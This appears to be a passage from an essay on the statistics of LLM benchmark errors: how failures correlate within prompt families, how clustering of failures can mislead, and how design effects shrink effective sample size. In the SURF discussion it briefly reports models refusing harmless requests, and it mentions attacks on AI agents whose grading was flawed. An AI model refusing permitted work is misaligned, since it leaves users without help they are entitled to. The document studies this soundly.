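Each model also answered the prompts at a lower reasoning setting, which comes close to the direct test of reasoning that the studies of repeated prompts lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 5.1% of runs at low effort and 2.2% at the highest effort, but its chance of failing four runs of a prompt in a row was 2.1% at both settings. The extra reasoning removed intermittent errors and left the ones that repeated. After one failure, three more runs all failed 41% of the time at low effort and 94% of the time at the highest effort.

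The same percentage rose clearly in six of the top 12 models, including this one, and stayed about level or fell in the other six. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent in most models.

Reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. If a model misreads a picture, further reasoning may start from the wrong description.

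### Different models fail the same prompt

Different models tend to fail the same prompts. Kelly and colleagues found that in families where at least three of the 18 models had failures, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. The figure would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In 83 of the 122 families where at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for half or more of the failures.

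These errors look nearly random across the family when only one model's answers are compared, but comparing different models shows that something about the prompt makes the errors more likely. The new content may include something many models struggle with, such as a crowded picture, or it may be harder for everyone.

A variant that most models fail may also be faulty. Kelly and colleagues audited the prompts manually, and a model that reviewed the failures flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. But the human testers saw only the seeds, so the variant that 15 of the 18 models failed has no human score, although it passed the audit. Human scores on the most-failed variants would show whether people fail them too.

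The 18 models come from only three companies, so their results are not 18 independent pieces of evidence either. *ReverseMath* (2026) tested models on reversed versions of mathematics problems that they had solved in the original form. Closely related models had more failed problems in common than unrelated models did. The paper suggests shared training data as one possible reason.

### How the choice of prompts affects the result

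The low ICC partly reflects the way Kelly and colleagues selected the prompts. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Variants had to meet the same condition with seven models. This removed tasks that were easy for every model. They also removed hard tasks by dropping any family whose seed fewer than three out of four people could solve. They then dropped the faulty families and cut each remaining family from five prompts to four, removing a variant that the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the easiest redundant one.

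Each of these steps makes the remaining families more alike in difficulty. An ICC depends on differences between families, so removing the easiest and hardest ones lowers it.

Screening with the panel also admitted prompts that models had failed only by chance. If each of seven models has a 1% chance of failing a prompt on each run, at least one failure will occur in 28 runs about 25% of the time. An author who keeps writing variants will soon find some that qualify this way, and there is no reason to expect such failures to carry over to the rest of the family. Only six of the 321 seeds failed to yield four qualifying variants.

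Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the prompts, and that these models do about equally well on seeds and variants. This answers the worry that the prompts target the models tested. But the selection still removed easy and hard families, so the ICC for an ordinary sample of simple tasks could be considerably higher.

High scores make an ICC harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra failed only 73 of its 3,264 runs, and its family score implies about ten failing families, so an ICC for this model rests on very few cases. Near the top of a scale, an ICC can also be low despite almost complete agreement. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed 83% to 100% of the time on whether a consultation's recommended follow-up was appropriate,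 but the ICC was only 0.33.

Similarly, at 95.6% accuracy, an ICC between 0.09 and 0.20 means that Gemini 4 Carbon gets two prompts in a family both right or both wrong 92% to 93% of the time. In most of those pairs, it gets both right.

Still, the high scores don't explain the weak link between prompts, because the link is also weak in models that fail often. The six lowest-ranked models got 69% to 87% of runs right. Their family scores were about 18% to 33% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one, compared with 12% to 30% for the top 12. The selection of prompts is a more serious objection than the high scores.

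### MortarBench

Toles and colleagues found much stronger repetition of errors in MortarBench, their mortgage-lending test. Its 47 questions are based on ones users asked a working chatbot, such as which of an applicant's deposits count as large. For each question, a program edits an invented applicant's bank statement and loan profile until the correct answer is the one the researchers want. Each question comes with four sets of documents. For yes-or-no questions, the correct answer is "yes" for two sets and "no" for the other two. For most other questions, two sets contain matching transactions or accounts and two contain none.

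This gives pairs of cases with the same question and the same kind of answer but different documents. Toles and colleagues ran seven models three times on every case and measured how often a model failed the second case in a pair when it had failed the first, and how often when it had passed the first. The table's last column is the difference between those two rates. If the two cases are equally hard, the difference equals the correlation between them, so it can be compared to an ICC.

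| Model | Error rate | Fails second after failing first | Fails second after passing first | Risk ratio | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2% | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6% | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0% | 61.3% | 10.9% | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5% | 84.8% | 17.6% | 4.8 | 0.67 |
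| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5% | 73.5% | 17.3% | 4.3 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 | 0.58 |

Depending on the model, 61% to 86% of the errors on the first case recurred on the second. The risk ratio is a poor way to rank the models by how strongly their failures repeat, because a high error rate limits how large the ratio can be. Mistral has the lowest ratio for this reason, even though its failures are more strongly correlated than DeepSeek's.

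Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of the errors come from false beliefs. The data show convincingly that the errors cluster on particular questions, but guessing on hard questions can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, a model that flips a coin on a fifth of the items reaches a risk ratio of 9. Only half of that model's failures recur, a smaller share than in MortarBench. But most MortarBench questions ask for a list, and a guessed list is much less likely to be right than a coin flip, so guessing could make failures recur more often there.

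A hypothetical model with no false beliefs could produce the same results as Gemini. It would always be right on 70% of the questions and have a 24% chance of success on each attempt at the other 30%. Its error rate would be 23%. It would repeat 76% of its failures and fail 7.1% of the time after a success, for a risk ratio of 10.7.

Some of the repeated errors seem to come from a general habit rather than a belief about one question. On questions about transactions, Gemini included at least one wrong transaction 36.7% of the time and never left out a right one. When Toles and colleagues had it rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5 and discarded everything below 5, the share of fully correct answers rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. A model that includes anything doubtful will make the same kind of mistake on new documents. So will a model that defines a term differently from the answer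 key, for instance by counting a monthly payment to a roommate as rent when the key does not.

The best evidence for false beliefs comes from the researchers' reading of 36 wrong answers by Gemini. They attributed eight to missing domain knowledge, such as not knowing that some wire transfers are domestic. In 12 others, the model misclassified a transaction, for example by treating a personal loan as a "buy now, pay later" purchase. Some of these errors plainly reflect mistaken beliefs and would probably recur. In ten more, the model failed to match values between the documents, and in four it misinterpreted the question. Those errors could reflect either beliefs or slips.

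Comparing the three runs on the same documents would help separate systematic errors from guesses. If an answer was wrong in the same way every time, guessing would be an unlikely explanation. The published analysis pools the runs instead.

### ASyMOB

Much larger families of variants can show whether a model has trouble with the same underlying problem across many kinds of change. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, built 35,368 questions from 100 seed problems in university mathematics, with 195 to 483 questions per seed. Their rule was to change the expression but not the method needed to solve it. For example, ∫x²e^(Fx) dx would count as a variant of ∫x²eˣ dx because integration by parts solves both, but ∫x^(2B)eˣ dx would not, because it needs more advanced functions.

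Some variants contain extra symbols like F. Others replace the symbols with numbers of up to ten digits, or insert complicated expressions equal to 1. Shalyt and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and code access, with one run per question. Average accuracy was 74.6% on the seeds and 46.8% on the whole set.

Many of the variants are harder than their seeds, some deliberately, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that models rely on memory. A better test is the variant in which every added symbol equals 1. The mathematics is the same as in the seed, but some models still lost at least half of their accuracy.

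To see whether a seed had a lasting effect, the researchers predicted each result from the model's general strength and from how the other models did on the same question. They subtracted this prediction from the actual result to get a residual, which shows whether the model did unusually well or badly given how hard the question was for the other models. They then compared the residuals between kinds of variant derived from the same seed.

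For the typical model, the correlation was 0.78 between symbolic and numerical variants, and 0.73 between two sets of numerical variants. So a model that was unusually weak on a seed's symbolic variants was usually weak on its numerical variants too. The correlation with the original seed was only 0.30 to 0.43.

Noise alone could account for most of the gap between the higher and lower correlations, so the gap doesn't show that the seeds test something different from their variants. The higher correlations are between averages over many questions, about 13 per seed for the symbolic variants and 46 for the main numerical ones. The lower ones involve a single answer to a single question, which is much noisier. If any two residuals from one seed, including the seed's own, correlate at just 0.12, the two averages will correlate at about 0.74, while the answer to the seed will correlate with the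 numerical average at about 0.32. Both values are close to the published ones.

Prior exposure to the seeds may also contribute, since 55 of them came from published benchmarks and competitions. Shalyt and colleagues gave three models the original problem and its answer along with each variant. Accuracy rose by 2, 27 and 43.5 points on the variants in which every symbol was 1, but by only 2 to 7 points on average on more heavily altered ones. A model that had memorised a seed would similarly do well on it but gain little on most variants.

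A seed has a modest effect on any single answer, and the effect becomes clear only in an average over dozens of answers. The correlation of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that two variants of a seed usually succeed or fail together. Shalyt and colleagues estimate that, after their adjustments, the 35,368 answers from a model carry about as much information as 1,440 independent ones. If all the variants of each seed had the same outcome, the answers would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

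### Why the correlations differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears on a common scale. For a model with a 5% error rate, an ICC of 0.09 corresponds to a risk ratio of 3, and an ICC of 0.20 to a risk ratio of 6. Humanity's First Exam and MortarBench are therefore in the same range when compared only by risk ratio. The difference between correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 and correlations of 0.50 to 0.73 still needs explaining. The ASyMOB figures don't belong in this comparison, because they are correlations between averages and leave out the difficulty that all models share.

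Selection is one likely cause. Toles and colleagues chose questions that loan officers would find useful and didn't require any model to fail them, so the easy questions stayed in. In the coin-flip example, removing the easy items lowered the ICC to 0. MortarBench's question types also differ widely in difficulty. Gemini got 97% of the yes-or-no questions right but scored 72% on transaction lists, even with partial credit. Any spread in difficulty makes failure on one case of a question a better predictor of failure on another.

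The experiments also differ in how similar their variants are. MortarBench keeps the question's exact wording and changes the documents. In Humanity's First Exam, each prompt in the colour family asks about different letters in a new picture, so a model has to take slightly different steps and faces different obstacles each time.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested a small neural network that had to interpret instructions in an invented language. The researchers took 100 instructions and changed only the made-up words and the colours they stood for, in every possible combination. The network got 51 of the instructions right in every combination, 25 wrong in every combination, and had mixed results on the other 24. The intraclass correlation (ICC) must therefore be at least 0.74, whatever the exact results on those 24.

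A slightly larger change had a very different effect. The network could handle instructions of the form "x surround x after x thrice", with the same colour in all three places, but it failed in many versions of the language when the first colour differed from the other two. Both instructions follow the same general rule, but a researcher could reasonably put them in one family or in two.

A family of questions can be defined as narrowly or as broadly as a researcher chooses. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found an ICC near 0.9 among questions generated from the same maintenance rule. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses much broader families, treating each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as one group of about 859 questions. Its median ICC is 0.001, although this measures the gap between two models' results rather than the correctness of one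 model. The next table orders four of the studies by how much the members of a group have in common.

| Study | What stays the same | What changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* | The instruction's structure | Words and colours | At least 0.74 |
| Toles and colleagues | The question and the kind of answer | The documents | 0.50 to 0.73 |
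| Kelly and colleagues | The skill | The picture or text, and details of the question | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* | The subject | The whole question | Median 0.001, for the gap between two models |

The correlation falls as the groups become looser, as expected if it depends on the distance between variants. But the four studies used different models, tasks and selection rules, so they can't prove that distance is the cause. Selection alone might explain much of the low figure in the third row.

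An ICC therefore depends on how researchers group their prompts as well as on the model they test. If Kelly and colleagues had defined a family as four questions about one picture, a bunch of overlapping keys could have caused errors on all four. The same weakness would then have produced a higher ICC, and the errors would have looked systematic across the family.

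## Grouping failures into clusters and testing the clusters

The studies described so far fixed their groups in advance by writing several versions of an item or several questions about one skill. Researchers can also collect everything a model got wrong, look for groups among the failures, and then check whether the failures in each group have a common cause. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, but it can also produce convincing groups of unrelated failures, because clustering algorithms look for groups whether or not a common cause exists.

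### From a list of failures to a named cluster

Most versions follow the same steps. Researchers collect the failures and represent each one as a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how far apart any two are. A clustering algorithm groups failures that lie close together. A person or a language model then reads a few members of each cluster and names it, for example "ignores the word 'not'". Finally, the researchers test whether the name predicts failures on items that were not used to form the cluster.

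The choice of numbers largely determines what the clusters mean.

| How researchers represent a failure | What tends to cluster together | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding of the question: numbers that a language model assigns so that similar meanings get similar numbers | Questions on one topic, and all variants of one item | Different mistakes on one topic end up together |
| Embedding of a written description of the error | Errors that the describer put in similar words | The describer may be wrong about the cause |
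| Record of which models fail the item | Items that the same models fail | The models may fail them for different reasons |

Domino (2022) applied the idea to image classifiers. It embedded the pictures, looked for regions of the embedding space where the classifier was often wrong, and described each region in words. InfEmbed (2023) was stricter, requiring the errors in a group to have the same cause. It represented each test case by the estimated influence of the training examples on the model's answer, so it grouped two errors together if the same training examples had pushed the model towards both. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models, because it requires access to the model's internals and training data.

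### Clustering items by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups benchmark questions mainly by which models fail them. The study took 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed. Saban represents each question with two vectors, a text embedding and the 18 models' results. He scales both vectors to the same length, multiplies the embedding by 0.1 and the results by 0.9, and joins them. Squaring the distance between questions also squares these weights, so a difference in results counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in meaning.

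Two standard algorithms then produce the clusters. UMAP compresses each joined list to 30 numbers and is designed to keep close neighbours close. HDBSCAN then finds dense regions by linking points that lie within a certain distance of each other, treating points in sparse areas as further apart than they are. As the distance limit shrinks, the linked points split into separate groups. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of limits and have at least ten members, and it leaves the other points out as noise. GPT-5.4 named each cluster from its five most central questions.

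This produced 25 clusters and left out 3% of the questions. Most clusters mixed questions from different benchmarks, such as science and school mathematics. Saban measured how well separated the clusters were with the silhouette score. A point's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The average here was 0.119.

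That is low, so Saban ran a permutation test. It shuffled each model's results across the questions 1,000 times and recalculated the silhouette under the original cluster labels. The real silhouette in that run was 0.140. The shuffled average was −0.085, and no shuffle came close to the real value.

This test is much too easy to pass because the algorithm fitted the labels to the real data but not to the shuffled data. For example, points spaced evenly along a line have no groups, but treating each half of the line as a cluster gives an average silhouette of about 0.63. Shuffling the points while keeping the labels lowers it to about 0, so these two meaningless clusters would pass the test as highly significant. A fair comparison would run the clustering again on every shuffle. Saban decided against this because of the computation required and expected it to make no difference to the conclusion.

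Re-clustering would still not account for difficulty. Shuffling each model's results separately removes any pattern of some questions being harder for every model, so the real data would cluster more strongly than the shuffled data even if difficulty were the only pattern present. Saban classifies 836 of the 1,253 questions as universal failures. Questions that every model fails have identical results, so only their text, which is given little weight, can separate them.

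Missing data adds another artificial pattern. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps, which made up 55.2% of all entries, with each model's average. Questions from those three benchmarks therefore have the same values for those 12 models, whatever mistakes the models make. Saban also reports choosing the weight of 0.1 based on the silhouette, but three of the five other weights had higher silhouettes, up to 0.28. The chosen weight did leave the fewest questions unclustered.

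The study's better evidence comes from leaving out one model at a time. Saban rebuilt the clusters from the other 17 models and used them to choose 50 questions for ranking the clusters by how badly the left-out model did on them. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for a sample balanced across benchmarks. With 100 questions, the method no longer beat the balanced sample. Part of its advantage at 50 questions came from the design, since the method takes at least three questions from every cluster and the task is to rank those same clusters.

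A fairer test is to predict which clusters the missing model would mostly fail. Predictions copied from the most similar model's record ranked a failed cluster above a passed one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for predictions that followed the majority of models. Similar models therefore share patterns of failure. But two models can fail the same cluster even when the failures in it don't all have the same cause.

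Saban also applied the method to 363 dialogue tasks and five models, and the silhouette rose to 0.92. Five pass-or-fail results can form only 32 patterns, so many tasks share a pattern, and identical points make very tight clusters. The largest cluster contains 162 tasks that all five models failed, and the results alone can't show how many causes those failures had. In a further set of attacks on AI agents, one cluster revealed a grading fault. A model's verdicts on whether the attacks had succeeded differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from what had run on the network.

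### Separating shared causes from shared difficulty

Researchers can also measure whether failures occur together without forming clusters first. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. Each task has several checks, such as whether the agent corrected a file or released a shared lock, and the agent must pass all the required ones.

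The co-failure lift is the chance that a second check fails once one has failed, divided by the overall failure rate. A lift of 1 means that the failures are unrelated. The highest possible lift is one divided by the failure rate, because the chance of a second failure can't exceed 100%. The correlation between two checks is approximately (lift − 1) / (maximum lift − 1).

| Model | Checks failed | Lift | Highest possible lift | Approximate correlation | Lift on easy, middle and hard tasks |
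|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.0% | 1.49 | 2.70 | 0.29 | 2.10, 1.37, 1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% | 1.47 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 1.42, 0.96, 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.8% | 1.42 | 2.65 | 0.25 | 1.09, 1.00, 1.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 1.40 | 2.26 | 0.32 | 2.26, 1.17, 1.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 1.08, 1.01, 0.99 |

When failures occur together, the number of failed checks varies more from task to task than it would if failures were independent. Statisticians call this overdispersion. More tasks then have no failures. Claude Opus 5 passed every check on 25.2% of tasks, compared with the 10.8% expected if failures had occurred independently at the same rate.

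The last column shows how much of the lift comes from task difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lift of 1.42 overall but only 1.00 to 1.09 within each difficulty level, so its failures occur together mainly because some tasks are harder than others. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 still have a lift above 2 on easy tasks, so difficulty explains less of their lift.

Lai and colleagues interpret the high lifts as chain reactions on short tasks, where an early mistake ruins everything that follows. That interpretation depends on how they sorted the tasks, which the paper describes both as by the number of steps in the reference solution and as by how well the other models did. Sorting by number of steps doesn't fit the published figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 33% of checks on short and medium tasks and 48% on long ones. Differences that small, combined with the lifts within each group, would produce an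 overall lift of about 1.07 instead of 1.42. The high lifts therefore probably belong to tasks that other models did well on, which are not necessarily short.

A lift near 1 on hard tasks doesn't prove that the failures are unrelated either, because when nearly everything fails, there is little variation from which to detect a common cause. If a model fails 80% of checks, its lift can't exceed 1.25. Gemini 3.5 Flash used all 20 of its allowed steps on 89.2% of tasks, so one cause was behind a large part of its failures, but its lift was only 1.05.

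### Searching for failures and clustering them

A fixed benchmark may contain too few failures to form clusters. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) search for more. Starting from a benchmark question, GPT-5.2 writes either a question on a new topic or a close variant of an existing one, such as one with different names. GPT-5.2 can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer.

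The search builds next on the question with the highest score. The score is the share of the question's earlier offshoots that the model failed, plus a bonus that shrinks as more of its offshoots are tried. Suppose one question has had ten offshoots with seven failures, and another has had two with one failure. With 20 attempts so far in that branch and a standard weight on the bonus, they score 1.25 and 1.72. The search picks the second question because it has had fewer offshoots and so gets a larger bonus. Over time, the search returns more often to questions whose offshoots the model keeps failing.

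Huang and colleagues found that embedding only the questions grouped them by topic, so they had GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differed from the right one. They then embedded each question together with its description and clustered the results with HDBSCAN. To name a cluster, they gave a language model about three failures from its centre and several from its edge, pairing each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. If a model fails to convert miles to kilometres but converts kilograms to pounds correctly, the pair shows that "can't convert units" is too broad a name.

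For four models, failures on the existing benchmarks formed two to six clusters, while failures from the search formed 10 to 19. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of clusters reflects how diverse a model's failures are. But the average cluster held about 11 to 14 failures for each of the four models, so the algorithm may simply form more clusters of similar size when there are more failures. Between 32% and 51% of each model's failures belonged to no cluster.

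Human reviewers found the clusters coherent, which is evidence that the names describe them accurately. But a cluster of close variants would also look coherent, and the search is designed to produce close variants.

### When the clusters are just the items

Augmented batches make this problem much worse. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 20 items in eight wordings each, and the model fails five items in all eight wordings and passes everything else. In a text embedding, two wordings of the same item might lie 0.1 apart, and wordings of different items 0.8 apart. Clustering the 40 failures then returns five clusters of eight, with a silhouette of 0.875 (1 − 0.1/0.8). Each cluster is just one item in its eight wordings, but the researcher could mistake the five clusters for five distinct weaknesses with eight examples each.

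The 40 failures are five results, each counted eight times. If all 40 were wordings of one item with a wrong answer key, a single mistake by the researcher would look like 40 failures by the model. A quick check is to cluster the correct answers as well. In this example they form 15 clusters that are just as tight, so the tightness comes from how the researcher wrote the test, not from how the model fails.

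Grouping failures by item can also hide a cause that several items share. Suppose the phrase "at least" appears in four of the 20 items, and the model fails three of those four. It may have misread the phrase in all three, but the failures are in three different clusters.

If the researcher does notice the phrase, the strength of the evidence depends on whether each wording or each item counts as one observation. The model fails 24 of the 32 wordings that contain the phrase, when chance would give about eight. If all 160 answers were independent, the probability of a result this extreme would be less than one in a billion. But the model fails five of the 20 items, and the probability that at least three of those five would be among the four items with the phrase by chance is 3.2%. If the researcher had considered 20 unrelated features, each present in four items, at least one would match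 the failures this well 48% of the time.

The solution is to treat the family as the unit throughout. For clustering, each family gets one summary, such as its typical error and the share of its variants that failed. The five failed items then become five points, and a cluster must include several families to count as a pattern. Requiring at least ten failures per cluster isn't enough, because one family with 40 variants could meet that minimum alone. When only some variants in a family fail, the summary can also record how they differ from the ones that pass.

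Testing a cluster requires holding out whole families of wordings. If the researcher instead holds out a random fifth of the 160 answers, almost every held-out answer will have other wordings of the same item among the rest. A program that copies the result of the nearest wording will then predict almost perfectly without capturing why the model fails. With whole families held out, the nearest remaining wording belongs to a different item, so only a pattern that carries over between items will help.

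To build a shuffled baseline, the researcher moves each family's results as a block and then repeats the entire procedure, including the clustering and the search for a shared feature. The researcher then counts how often the best pattern in the shuffled data is as strong as the best pattern in the real data. This comparison accounts for all 20 features the researcher considered, which a test of the winning feature alone would not do.

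### Writing fresh variants

These checks can show that failures go together, but not that the cluster's name identifies the cause. The decisive test is to write new items based on the name and see whether the model fails those too. In the example, each new item would contain "at least" and have a partner that requires the same calculation without the phrase. Failing the new items but passing their partners supports the explanation. If the model fails both, the calculation is probably too hard. If it passes both, the name was wrong or the original failures were chance. Ideally, the person writing the new items should not see the original failures, to avoid copying some other feature they share.

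Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran a large test of rewordings to find ordinary prompts that trigger the wrong kind of response, such as refusing a harmless request or writing code that nobody asked for. Their search tool, SURF, describes prompts by attributes, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer". A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, and another model scores the responses from 0 to 100. SURF is then more likely to use the attributes of high-scoring prompts in the next round.

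They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, wrote 20 rewordings of each prompt and sampled 100 responses to each rewording, for a total of 90,000 responses per search. Apart from the searches for unwanted mathematics, the average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. The failures were therefore systematic across wordings, but less so across settings, because adding the instructions Anthropic publishes for its Claude models greatly reduced the failure rates.

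An average over rewordings can still hide large differences between them. When asked "Is 2+5=7?", Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to answer no and then give 7 as the correct sum. Murray and colleagues tried 60 versions of this question, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to 33 versions and never did to 16. A few versions, such as "Is 2+5≠7?", reverse the question, so no is the right answer. Haiku answered no every time to "Is 2.0+5=7?" but only 5% of the time to "Is 2+5.0=7?". About 90% of the variance in its answers lies between versions, so Haiku resembles Model A, whose failures depend on the wording.

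The rewordings stay close to the prompts the search found, so they test whether each failure recurs when the phrasing changes, but not whether the model fails on new items that share only the suspected cause.

### Why failures found by search look weaker on retest

A search keeps every prompt that failed, including those that failed by luck. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, a model fails 50 of them 80% of the time and the other 950 only 5% of the time. Running each prompt once produces about 88 failures, 40 from the first group and 48 from the second. When the researcher runs those 88 again, only 39% fail, even though neither the model nor the wording has changed. This drop is called regression to the mean.

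Repeating the selection helps. About 34 of the prompts fail both times, and 75% of those will fail on a third run. The fair estimate always comes from runs that were not used for the selection.

The effect grows with the size of the search. With its usual settings, SURF can generate 108,000 candidate prompts for one kind of failure (360 per round, 20 rounds, 15 parallel searches), and it keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some of those will have scored highly because the model gave an unusual response or because the judge was too harsh. Murray and colleagues avoid this bias in their reported rates by using new samples. Huang and colleagues' search has only one recorded answer for each question, so some of the clustered failures may be one-off errors.

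A retest that uses only rewordings can't separate this effect from the effect of the wording, so researchers also need new runs of the original prompt, as in any comparison of wordings.

### Inserting and removing the suspected cause

Fresh variants are more informative when the researcher controls the suspected cause of failure. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) did this for six small clusters of problems in mathematics, logic and predicting what code will do. A language model compared wrong solutions with correct ones and proposed five causes of failure for each cluster. Yang then inserted these causes into problems the tested model had solved, and removed or simplified them in problems it had failed, recalculating the correct answer where necessary.

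Causes can interact, so Yang measured their importance with Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither of two causes present, 60% with only A, 80% with only B, and 30% with both. Adding A lowers accuracy by 30 points when B is absent and 50 when B is present, so A's value is 40 points. Adding B lowers it by 10 points when A is absent and 30 when A is present, so B's value is 20. The two values add up to the full 60-point drop. With five causes, the calculation requires the accuracy for each of 32 combinations.

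The highest value was 0.37, for calculating areas in one of the mathematics clusters. In a cluster of code problems with loops, the main cause was updating a variable regardless of the condition attached to it, at 0.27. Yang then repeated the procedure on samples of 5 to 40 problems from each cluster. Typically, about four out of five proposed causes recurred, but their ranking was less stable. Even with 40 problems, two runs put only about 67% to 72% of the pairs of causes in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings.

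Difficulty is a problem here too, because inserting or removing an area calculation also changes the number of steps. For comparison, the experiment needs to insert and remove some other step of similar length and difficulty, just as *Compared to What?* compared changes of gender with ordinary paraphrases.

Murray and colleagues used such a comparison to study Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. Some of that data consisted of short extraction tasks in a fixed format, with headings such as "Context:" and brief answers. The researchers suspected that the format alone triggered short answers, so they applied it to 1,500 reasoning questions. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, barely changed on the same questions, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder.

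Murray and colleagues also changed the training data. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also rejected true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding examples with true inventions, made the model reject fewer true claims, while it still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This experiment comes closest to meeting InfEmbed's requirement that the errors in a group be wrong for the same reason, because removing the suspected reason reduced the errors.

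### Known medical mistakes

Experts can also define the groups. MedMistakes is a collection of clinical mistakes by language models that doctors have confirmed and tagged with concepts such as triage. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used it to ask whether more consistent models repeat fewer of these mistakes. They measured consistency by having a model produce something, such as an example of a concept, and later judge whether its output met the request.

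Across ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on medical exam questions. According to the statistical fit, a model that repeats 40% of the mistakes would repeat about 48% if its consistency score rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict which mistakes the model would repeat.

As with the 40 failures, the strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but only ten models. The p-value is below one in a million when the analysis allows only for similarities within each concept, but rises to 0.036 when it also allows for similarities within each model. The relationship is also considerably weaker without one of the 12 consistency tests, in which the model has to recognise that a correct answer has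 an incomplete justification.

Mancoridis and Hitzig ask how often a model repeats a failure when the clinical case changes only superficially. But their data contain only one yes-or-no result for each model and mistake, so the data can't show whether a mistake recurs in other versions of the case.

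## How much a test built on a few sentences can show

Suppose a researcher writes five sentences that contain a double negative, makes 40 variants of each, and finds that a model misreads most of the 200. Variants and reruns can establish that the model fails on these five sentences. The much broader conclusion that it fails on sentences with double negatives also covers sentences the researcher never wrote, so supporting it requires testing more sentences, and extra variants of the same five add little.

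### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. If the analysis allows only for differences between people, it shows that another 50 people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns faster in general, because these 20 nouns may happen to be short or familiar.

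Statisticians call a factor "fixed" when the conclusions cover only the cases tested, and "random" when those cases are a sample from a larger set. Language researchers treated the words they tested as fixed in the analysis but then drew conclusions about language in general, a mistake that Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* made widely known. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits Coleman with raising the issue in 1964 and says it may also apply to pictures, faces and logic problems.

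Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which people respond to a sample of words, to measure how often the usual statistical tests report an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between people, or only between words, reported one at least ten times as often as intended.

Rerunning a model is like adding more people to these experiments. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, publishes error bars that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These error bars don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. When Messing recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and for the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

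Treating sentences as fixed is sometimes appropriate. A company that uses the same five sentences in every form letter needs to know only how the model handles those five. Messing notes that a 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the larger set they represent.

### Why 200 answers can be worth only ten

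The value of extra variants depends on the ICC, the correlation between the correctness of two answers from one family, written ρ here. Let σ² be the variance of a single answer's correctness and m the number of variants per sentence. The average of one family's m answers then has variance

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the m answers themselves. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different answers, each of which contributes a covariance of ρσ². Averaging over k independent families divides the result by k. If all km answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/km, so correlation within families multiplies it by

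design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

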